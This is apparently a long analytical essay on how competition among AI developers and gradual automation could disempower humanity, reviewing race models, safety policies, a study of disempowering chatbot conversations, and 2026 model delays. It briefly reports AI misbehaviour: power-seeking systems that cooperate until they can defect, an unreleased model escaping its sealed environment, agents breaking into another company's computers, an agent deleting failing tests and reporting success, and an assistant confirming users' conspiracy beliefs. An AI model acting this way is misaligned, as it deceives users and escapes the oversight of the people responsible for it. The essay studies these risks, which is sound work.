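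The second half of Christiano's account does involve AI that seeks power. Training might produce systems that seek influence, since such systems could gain it by behaving well. They would be useful and harmless until a war or a major cyberattack made recovery impossible, and would then stop cooperating. Christiano says both halves may happen if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if they did build such AI.

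In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) imagines software that automates management spreading through nearly every industry, because companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can persuade a court that they do harm. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

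Critch then retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them all. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who still arrive even if different people lead at different times and someone wanders off and has to catch up. Persuading one company to hold back may therefore achieve little, and it could be easier to change the conditions they all compete under.

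The story doesn't explain why a company that faithfully served its shareholders would destroy the water they drink without even warning them. Critch partly explains this by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training for productive business practices, so some AI systems in the story are misaligned after all. Boards might also knowingly accept less faithful systems if checking each decision lost them business, but people would have to keep accepting this as the damage grew. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. The stories describe how this could happen, but they give no basis for so high an estimate.

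In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In an illustration set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake images and reports have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. None of these problems would end civilization on its own, but each makes the others harder to solve.

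Accumulated damage can greatly increase the risk of collapse. Suppose a society collapses only under shocks so severe that they come once a century on average. Its chance of collapse in a given decade is about 10 percent. If accumulated damage weakens it so much that a once-a-decade shock is enough, the chance rises to about 65 percent, even though shocks are no more frequent.

The society Kasirzadeh describes becomes visibly fragile, while the one Kulveit and colleagues fear may run smoothly. Backup power stations and trustworthy news would make a collapse less likely, but they would do much less to restore human influence over an efficient economy that no longer depended on people.

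### Ownership, votes and taxes

People could lose their work without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules. Someone who hires a manager, for example, depends on that manager but can still dismiss them. Under the paper's definition, permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. The most obvious means are ownership, votes and taxes.

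If people own the companies that use AI, profits can replace their wages, and competition need not take those profits away quickly. Suppose two investment funds start out equal and both earn 5 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays 1 percent of its wealth to human owners each year. After a century, the fund that pays its owners still holds 27 percent of the combined wealth and is about 48 times as rich as when it began. Keeping people comfortable may therefore cost a fast-growing economy very little. But after five centuries, the same fund holds less than 1 percent of the total. If nobody seizes their property, ownership protects people against absolute disempowerment for a long time, but it offers less protection against relative disempowerment.

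The example also assumes that the owners keep up with new opportunities. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge points out that England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Nobody had to confiscate their land, because factories became more important than farms. Today's shareholders might avoid this by investing in whatever grows fastest, as index funds do automatically, but people who own little besides their ability to work would still need help from the state.

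*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, accepts that AI systems may control a large part of the economy. It relies on politics to protect people, because humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments can redistribute wealth to those who lose their jobs. Retired people show that a group can have political influence without working, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who can strike or refuse to pay taxes if a government stops counting the votes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what would happen to the right to vote once nobody had that leverage.

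*Position* urges governments to tax tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense because workers have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still need them. But a token tax would make governments depend on income from AI, as oil states depend on oil. It would protect people better if the law sent the money straight to citizens and was very hard to repeal. A country would also have to stop companies from moving their AI abroad to avoid the tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

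### Why loyal AI might not be enough

If everybody had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, people might see the danger coming and agree on how to avoid it. But an adviser that does what its owner wants may still recommend something that leaves everyone worse off.

Suppose a hundred firms each pay their workers £1 million a year, and the workers spend all of it evenly across the hundred firms. An AI system could do the work of any firm's staff for £500,000. If one firm replaces its staff, it saves £500,000 and loses only £10,000 in sales, because its former workers did 99 percent of their shopping elsewhere. Each firm's loyal adviser therefore recommends replacing the staff, without disobeying or deceiving anyone. When all hundred firms do this, each saves £500,000 but loses £1 million in sales. If the owners of the AI suppliers spend their new income, sales may recover, but the firms will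 then be making what those owners want to buy.

This is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI system is not enough. An AI adviser could warn its owner that all the firms were heading for a loss, but the warning would not make it profitable for one firm to keep its workers while the others dismissed theirs.

Besides giving warnings, a hundred AI advisers could negotiate an agreement in minutes and check that every firm kept to it, which might have taken human managers years. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Whether these tools would be enough depends on what the owners want. If the owners all regretted the outcome, the tools could help them coordinate a way out. But if they were content to replace their workers, even well-aligned advisers would not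 protect the workers, because each adviser would be loyal to an owner.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios assume almost undisturbed progress in AI. In Jedlička's view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that would slow the process. People appear in these scenarios mainly as onlookers, but throughout history they have organised against technologies that threatened their way of life. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters were.

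Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly. Some societies might limit AI while others come to depend on it, so a global, permanent loss of human influence seems less likely than different outcomes in different places.

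The forecasts may change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A belief that AI will soon take over could instead provoke enough resistance to prevent a takeover. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of advanced AI disrupts society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it arrives.

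This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker one to the claim that people would lose influence if nothing interrupted the process. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, and devote a section of their paper to how. Their mechanism also suggests that the kind of resistance Jedlička describes should become less effective as AI replaces more people, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites had little lasting direct effect. A government that suppressed a revolt might also end up stronger. And society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

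The differences between regions matter only if the more cautious ones can stay competitive. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which limit AI to protect their citizens will fall behind, and that the most powerful economies will be those where people have the least influence. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but does not show that a country which resists successfully could compete with one that does not.

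### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that AI already weakens people's control over their own lives. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and two people who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI systems read the conversations and produced ratings and summaries. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

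The ratings covered whether a conversation could disempower someone by giving them false beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgment with the AI's, or leading them to hand over important personal decisions. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged.

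| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | under 1% |

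Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer than severe distortion of reality, but each still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Small rates can affect many people. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could count a regretted message only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned the regret.

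Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unclear. New models came out shortly before the rise, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

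Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This gives some reason to doubt that AI advisers will warn people against relying on them too much. A company that trained its assistant mainly on such ratings might teach it to encourage reliance, and a company whose assistant told users to decide for themselves could lose customers. Anthropic's training may not have this effect. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic model of human preferences to choose among Claude's answers to 360 test prompts, the rate of disempowering answers did not change substantially.

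All this is only indirect evidence about gradual disempowerment. Someone who asks Claude how to answer every message from a partner may still have a job, a vote and a pension fund. A society could also lose its influence without anyone being deceived. An accountant whose employer replaces the whole department with AI loses income and bargaining power, even if she understands exactly what happened and her values haven't changed. Software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment by the study's measure. But AI could take over this work from people, so conversations that look among the safest for individual users may contribute to the economic change that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

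Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that individuals' reliance on AI could reduce human influence over society. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will compete with people who use AI assistants. If those who let AI make their decisions get more done, they may win jobs and audiences from those who don't, and the work that shapes the economy and culture may reflect human values less and less. Testing this would require following workers and firms over several years. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's influence on society more directly, for example through AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions it makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision.

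## Whether competing developers can hold back

Most arguments for a lasting danger assume that a developer that makes sacrifices for safety loses ground to developers that do not. Without this assumption, Kulveit and colleagues would have little reason to expect firms to drop human oversight. The assumption is plausible when a precaution slows a company down and customers don't notice it, but less plausible when the precaution improves the product. Despite competition, two leading developers chose to delay some of their own models in 2026.

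### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

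How much a team can gain by being reckless depends on μ, the upper limit of the range of team capabilities. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which is rarely enough to overtake a much more capable rival. If they range from 0 to 0.1, recklessness matters far more than capability.

Suppose that *e* is 1, everyone can see everyone else's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader takes full precautions, the second team can win by lowering its safety to just under 0.7. It would prefer that 70 percent chance of success to a defeat it values at nothing. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3. Now the second team could overtake only by dropping all precautions, which would make a disaster certain, so it gives up. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. It would need a lead of at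 least 1 to take full precautions and still win.

When μ is 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

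Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous because they will risk more to keep a rival from winning. Adding more teams usually makes it more dangerous too. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and one team among five will probably lose, so it gives up less by dropping them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms similarly shifts its resources towards speed.

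Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risks. A leader that learns its lead is narrow cuts precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, have neither of these reasons to take extra risks.

In some cases, adding teams reduces the risk. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 6, going from two teams to five at *e* = 0.5 reduces the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the winner among five is rarely weak. Publishing every team's capability can also reduce it when hostility is low and capability matters little. With two teams, *e* = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 72 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 35 percent if each also knows the other's.

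### What rivals expect of each other

Teams in this model choose their precautions once, and the first to finish ends the race. Real developers watch one another for years and can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. If the danger is low, both race, and they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety research progresses faster, or the firms are more willing to wait for profits. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, the firms may end up racing.

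*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a two-firm model of this kind in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, because each needs to see that the other has slowed down too. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a poor argument for secrecy between companies trying to reach an agreement, though it may apply to companies with no prospect of one.

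A greater danger does not always make developers hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. Racing makes sense if a firm expects its rival to release a dangerous system regardless. A disaster would harm both firms, so waiting would not protect the firm, and the firm would lose the prize if the system turned out to be safe. Waiting protects a firm only if it makes the rival more likely to wait too.

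*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest. A country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race, which adds to the danger it faces. Those who recommend racing treat the rival's choice as fixed, and on that assumption speed looks best whatever the rival does. The paper also argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain.

People in a laboratory seem to respond to their rivals as well as to the risk itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and more money, but raised the player's risk of losing winnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, because early habits,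 the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed. Participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would treat a danger to everyone.

### When regulation helps

If firms cannot restrain themselves, a government might restrain them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when this would help. In the model, teams must complete a number of steps to win a large prize. Unsafe teams move faster than safe ones by a factor of *s*, but lose everything with probability *p*.

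Suppose the prize is close, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, and *p* is 60 percent. If two safe teams race, they finish together and share the prize, and each one's expected gain per step can be set at 1. Two unsafe teams also share the prize and reach it 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its gains only 40 percent of the time, so each expects 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Both would do better if both were safe. But an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize and can expect 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, while the safe team gets nothing. Teams that copy whichever strategy has the highest expected gain therefore become unsafe, although this leaves all of them worse off.

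A rule that forces everyone to be safe helps in this case. In general, teams do better if all are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 percent here. Imitation leads them to safety without a rule only when the risk is higher, with *p* above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. A rule is therefore useful between these two values. Below 33 percent, speed is worth the risk to teams, and a rule would reduce their gains. When the prize is very distant, the income from each step matters more than winning, and careful teams tend to do well without a rule if setbacks or detection are likely enough.

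This is a reason not to regulate every race in the same way, but it is a weak argument against regulating dangerous AI. The model measures welfare by the competing teams' average gain, which leaves out bystanders. Han, Pereira and colleagues find similar results when the teams share one another's setbacks, but a team that could win the prize may accept a risk that a bystander would not. A rule that costs developers money may still be worthwhile if it protects everyone else.

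### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies suggest that they take seriously the premise that competition makes it hard to hold back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. The October 2024 version restated a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, it explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

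Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise does not cover a close race against a careless rival, where models of AI races predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it. The leading developer in Armstrong and colleagues' race model similarly takes full precautions only when it is far enough ahead.

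OpenAI announced a clause of this kind in April 2025, in an update to its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI may not deploy highly capable models until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully raise overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind included a similar condition in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, warning that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

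These clauses show that companies expect pressure from rivals and want room to respond. They are weaker evidence that safety makes a company lose its competitive position, because a company might also want such a clause to avoid a burdensome promise. Legal duties, by contrast, still bind a company when a competitor is careless. OpenAI keeps a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for such duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act.

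### Delays in 2026

Developers' actions are better evidence than their promises of whether they can hold back. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sealed computing environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour, as quoted by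 Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. On the same day, OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*.

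A leading company can hold back for some weeks without immediate ruin, but it is harder to tell how much further it could go. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the same autumn, which limited what either lost to the other. OpenAI acted after security failures that could have damaged it badly had they continued. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training may therefore have hurt it less than it would have in a quieter month. The rise in Anthropic's shares is also ambiguous, because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had circulated the weekend before. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing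 down.

How much a developer loses by holding back depends on how closely others follow. Suppose the best model that anyone can download is three months behind a company's best product. A six-week delay would use up about half of that lead, though the true lead is longer if the company has stronger models it has not released. But if the company waited alone for a year, people could probably download a model as capable as the one it was holding back, and no developer can monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers.

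### Safety that customers can see

Competition can also reward safety directly. A customer who asks an AI agent to fix a program wants the program to work. If the agent deletes the failing tests and reports success, it has wasted the customer's money, and the customer may switch to a competitor. A company that can prevent this has a better product.

A company may not always have to choose between a capable model and a well-behaved one. Customers would not want an agent that does things they never authorised, so OpenAI may have been protecting its product as well as the public when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

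A product may serve its customers well while its developer takes risks that no customer sees. For example, OpenAI agents helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation.

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also reward some of this less visible safety, a process that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that leading the field to set an example speeds it up.

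One practice has spread roughly as this account predicts. In the autumn, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic's example.

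In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged such staff to leave instead. If many skilled people refuse to work for careless developers, carelessness becomes a greater disadvantage. But if only the most cautious leave, those who remain may care less about safety, and the companies may face less pressure from inside. The effect therefore depends on how hard it is to replace the people who leave.

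### Safety whose benefits fall on everyone

Competition is likely to push developers to make products safer when buyers benefit from the safety and can tell which products have it. The pressure is much weaker when most of the benefit goes to other people. An agent that deletes its owner's files harms a paying customer, but a model that helps a stranger build a biological weapon, or that thieves steal and use in attacks, may never have caused its paying customers any trouble.

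Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Spending $10 billion to remove the risk would prevent $100 billion of expected harm but save the company at most $1 billion. Making the company liable for the damage would not close this gap, because it could not pay. Insurers could make the company more careful about ordinary accidents by charging careless clients more, but no insurer could cover a loss of that size, and after human extinction nobody would be left to make a claim.

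A company without rivals would face the same temptation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Removing rivals would remove only the contest. Competition makes the gap harder to close voluntarily, because an owner who spent the $10 billion anyway would have less money than a rival who did not.

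Companies do provide some safety as a public good. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Companies may make such commitments out of conviction, to protect their reputations, to satisfy staff or because they expect future laws. The limits of acting alone are clearer when protections are more burdensome. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of the most capable systems protect them from theft by even well-resourced attackers, but presents this as an industry standard that the company cannot promise to meet alone.

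Amodei's latest proposals contain a similar gap. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic, acting alone, will try 14 days.

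## Why the danger could outlast the first powerful systems

A developer that waits two weeks or two months before using a new model has addressed the danger from that model only, and it and its rivals soon train others. Some people expect this to continue, so a world that has survived its first powerful AI systems must still survive the next ones. Others think the world has to get through the danger only once, because an early success will change the situation permanently. The two groups can agree about how dangerous the next ten years are and still disagree about the next thousand years.

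### Four patterns over time

Some dangers occur only once. In a working paper on when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient who survives the operation no longer faces that risk. Amodei's rite of passage is likewise a danger that ends once it is survived.

A danger can also continue at a steady rate. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 percent per decade, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century (0.99¹⁰) and about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the chance falls toward zero over longer periods.

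Alternatively, each new generation of AI might bring its own period of danger, which ends when people have learned to control that generation. The total risk then depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. If each generation carries a 1 percent risk, humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving fifty of them. If AI stopped improving after the fiftieth, this danger would end too.

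In a drift, society moves towards a state from which it cannot return, though no single year need be dangerous. Suppose people will lose all means of regaining control over an automated economy after 30 years, unless they first organise and secure their control for good. If they have a 5 percent chance of doing so each year, the chance that they never do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. For most of those 30 years the hazard rate is zero because people could still recover, but the danger is present throughout. After 30 years, they have either secured control or lost it. *State space of x-risk trajectories* treats both existential catastrophe and lasting safety as "absorbing states", which a civilization never leaves.

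The table gives the chance of survival in these four examples and in two more, where the risk starts at 10 percent per decade and then falls.

| Pattern | After a century | After a thousand years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage with a 10% risk | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Steady risk of 1% per decade | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Fifty generations of AI in a century, 1% risk each, then no more | 61% | 61% | 61% |
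| Drift that people secure or lose within 30 years | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 10% in the first decade, then half as much in each decade as in the one before | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% in the first decade, a half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on | 74% | 59% | 0% |

Both examples give humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, so no one could tell from surviving that long whether humanity had come through a single dangerous period or was living with a steady risk.

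The last two rows show that a lasting danger need not doom humanity, provided that it falls fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general rule. If *X* is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^−*X*, which is above zero only if *X* is finite. When the risk halves every decade, the sum is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20 percent. When it falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its first value, the sum grows without limit, although the risk itself gets as close to zero as anyone could wish. (The rule leaves out natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these threaten human survival with a probability below 1 in 870,000 per year.)

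### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, which helps to place competition among these patterns. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a state and grows with the time spent there. A large asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new state, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. There is some reason to leave a dangerous state quickly, but no general reason to hurry or delay a dangerous step.

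Competition creates both state risks and step risks. A multipolar world is a state, and some of its dangers, such as war between rivals, grow the longer it lasts. Competition also produces steps, because it gives developers a reason to build the next generation of AI with less care and before they fully understand the last one.

This makes it hard to say whether going slowly is safer. Suppose AI will pass through fifty generations, after which rivalry ends. Each generation brings a 1 percent risk, and rivalry adds 0.1 percent per year. At two generations a year, the process takes 25 years and humanity has a 59 percent chance of surviving it. At one generation every two years, the process takes a century, but if the extra time halves each generation's risk, the chance of survival rises to 70 percent. If rivalry instead adds 0.5 percent per year, the chance of survival is 47 percent on the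 slow route and 53 percent on the fast one. A delay of a few weeks adds almost nothing to the danger from rivalry, so it is worthwhile even if it improves safety only slightly. The case for a delay of decades depends much more on how dangerous the rivalry is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a similar contrast. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, stopping progress is fatal in the long run, because humanity stays at a dangerous level forever. Returning the world to 1924 would lower the risk for a while, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. If the danger comes from a series of risky experiments instead, faster progress only brings them forward, while stopping avoids the later ones. In a 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero.

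The danger from competition depends on how many powerful actors there are and how they treat one another. Faster technological progress shortens a rivalry only if it produces something that ends it.

### What each account predicts

Accounts of AI danger that blame competition predict different patterns of risk over time. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues describes a single dangerous period, because the first team to finish ends the race. If winning only puts a team ahead until the next generation of systems, the model describes repeated dangerous periods instead. The fear of feral AI best fits a steady rate of risk, because once many people can release a self-copying system, there is some chance each year that somebody does and nobody can contain it.

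Hendrycks describes a drift in which selfish systems gradually gain influence. Bostrom's 2004 scenarios and Hanson's model of space settlement also describe such a drift, though it takes far longer in Hanson's model.

The danger of gradual disempowerment could outlast the first powerful AI systems by decades without lasting for thousands of years, because it can end in two ways. Humans could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and the catastrophe would then have happened. Or people could secure their influence in a way that no longer depends on employers and governments needing their work. Critch's estimate, which puts most of the probability of such a catastrophe between 2030 and 2040, implies that the process would be short.

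People may not be able to secure their influence permanently. A country might write strong protections for its citizens into law and then find that rivals without them are pulling ahead. Its government would face pressure to weaken its protections every year, and in any year it might give in. Similarly, Lo and Zhao raise the possibility that AI systems' alignment could erode after human control ends. In these cases, drift that seems to have ended has only paused, and the danger looks more like a steady yearly risk.

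### The argument for a lasting danger

The reasoning behind the more pessimistic patterns has four premises:

1. New competitors keep arising after the first powerful AI systems have proved safe.
2. Later generations of AI do not automatically inherit the safety that people achieved in earlier ones.
3. Restraint continues to put those who practise it at a disadvantage.
4. Nothing ends the competition by default.

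If all four are true, each generation brings new systems that may be unsafe, built by actors with a reason to hurry, in a world that cannot stop them. Some danger remains for as long as this continues. The premises do not determine how large the danger is or how fast it falls, so they are compatible with both the 81 percent and the zero in the last column of the table. The conclusion that catastrophe is eventually certain also requires the claim that the danger stays above zero or falls too slowly.

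### Whether an early winner stops the contest

New competitors would stop arising if one developer or state got so far ahead that it could prevent them. Whether a small lead can become that large depends on how much AI speeds up its own improvement. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If progress is proportional to the capability already reached, both grow exponentially and the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. If progress is less than proportional, the ratio shrinks towards one. If it is more than proportional, the ratio grows, and a six-month lead can become overwhelming.

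In the talk cited earlier, Millidge argues that most real-world returns diminish, and therefore expects many competing AI systems rather than a single dominant one. Millidge adds that being the most powerful actor is far from being more powerful than all the others combined, so the strongest of ten actors may still lose to the other nine. Expecting many competing systems is a reasonable default, but it rests on a general observation about returns rather than a measurement of how much AI now contributes to AI research, and the expectation could change as that contribution grows.

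Even an actor with no outside rivals would have to prevent new ones from forming within its own territory, including among its own AI systems. Bostrom therefore requires a lasting singleton to have no internal or external rivals. Assadi, crediting Lukas Finnveden, notes that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. A winner on Earth might therefore end the contest for millions of years, but not permanently.

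### Whether safety passes to the next generation

Developers can copy an AI system exactly, which they cannot do with a trustworthy employee. Assadi gives several reasons why AI could preserve values better than people have. Books can be lost, and writing something down always loses some information, whereas digital error correction could keep a complicated set of values intact indefinitely. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI system does not have to age. If its goals do drift, its owners may be able to restore an earlier version.

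All this protects a system that stays the same, but competitors have little reason to leave theirs unchanged. Bostrom grants that careful checking could remove nearly all copying errors. But new traits can also arise when somebody combines parts from different minds, adds an ability or lets a system learn. Preventing every unexpected trait might require banning experiments, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. A ban would also come too late if some members of the population already had dangerous traits, since these would spread without further mutation.

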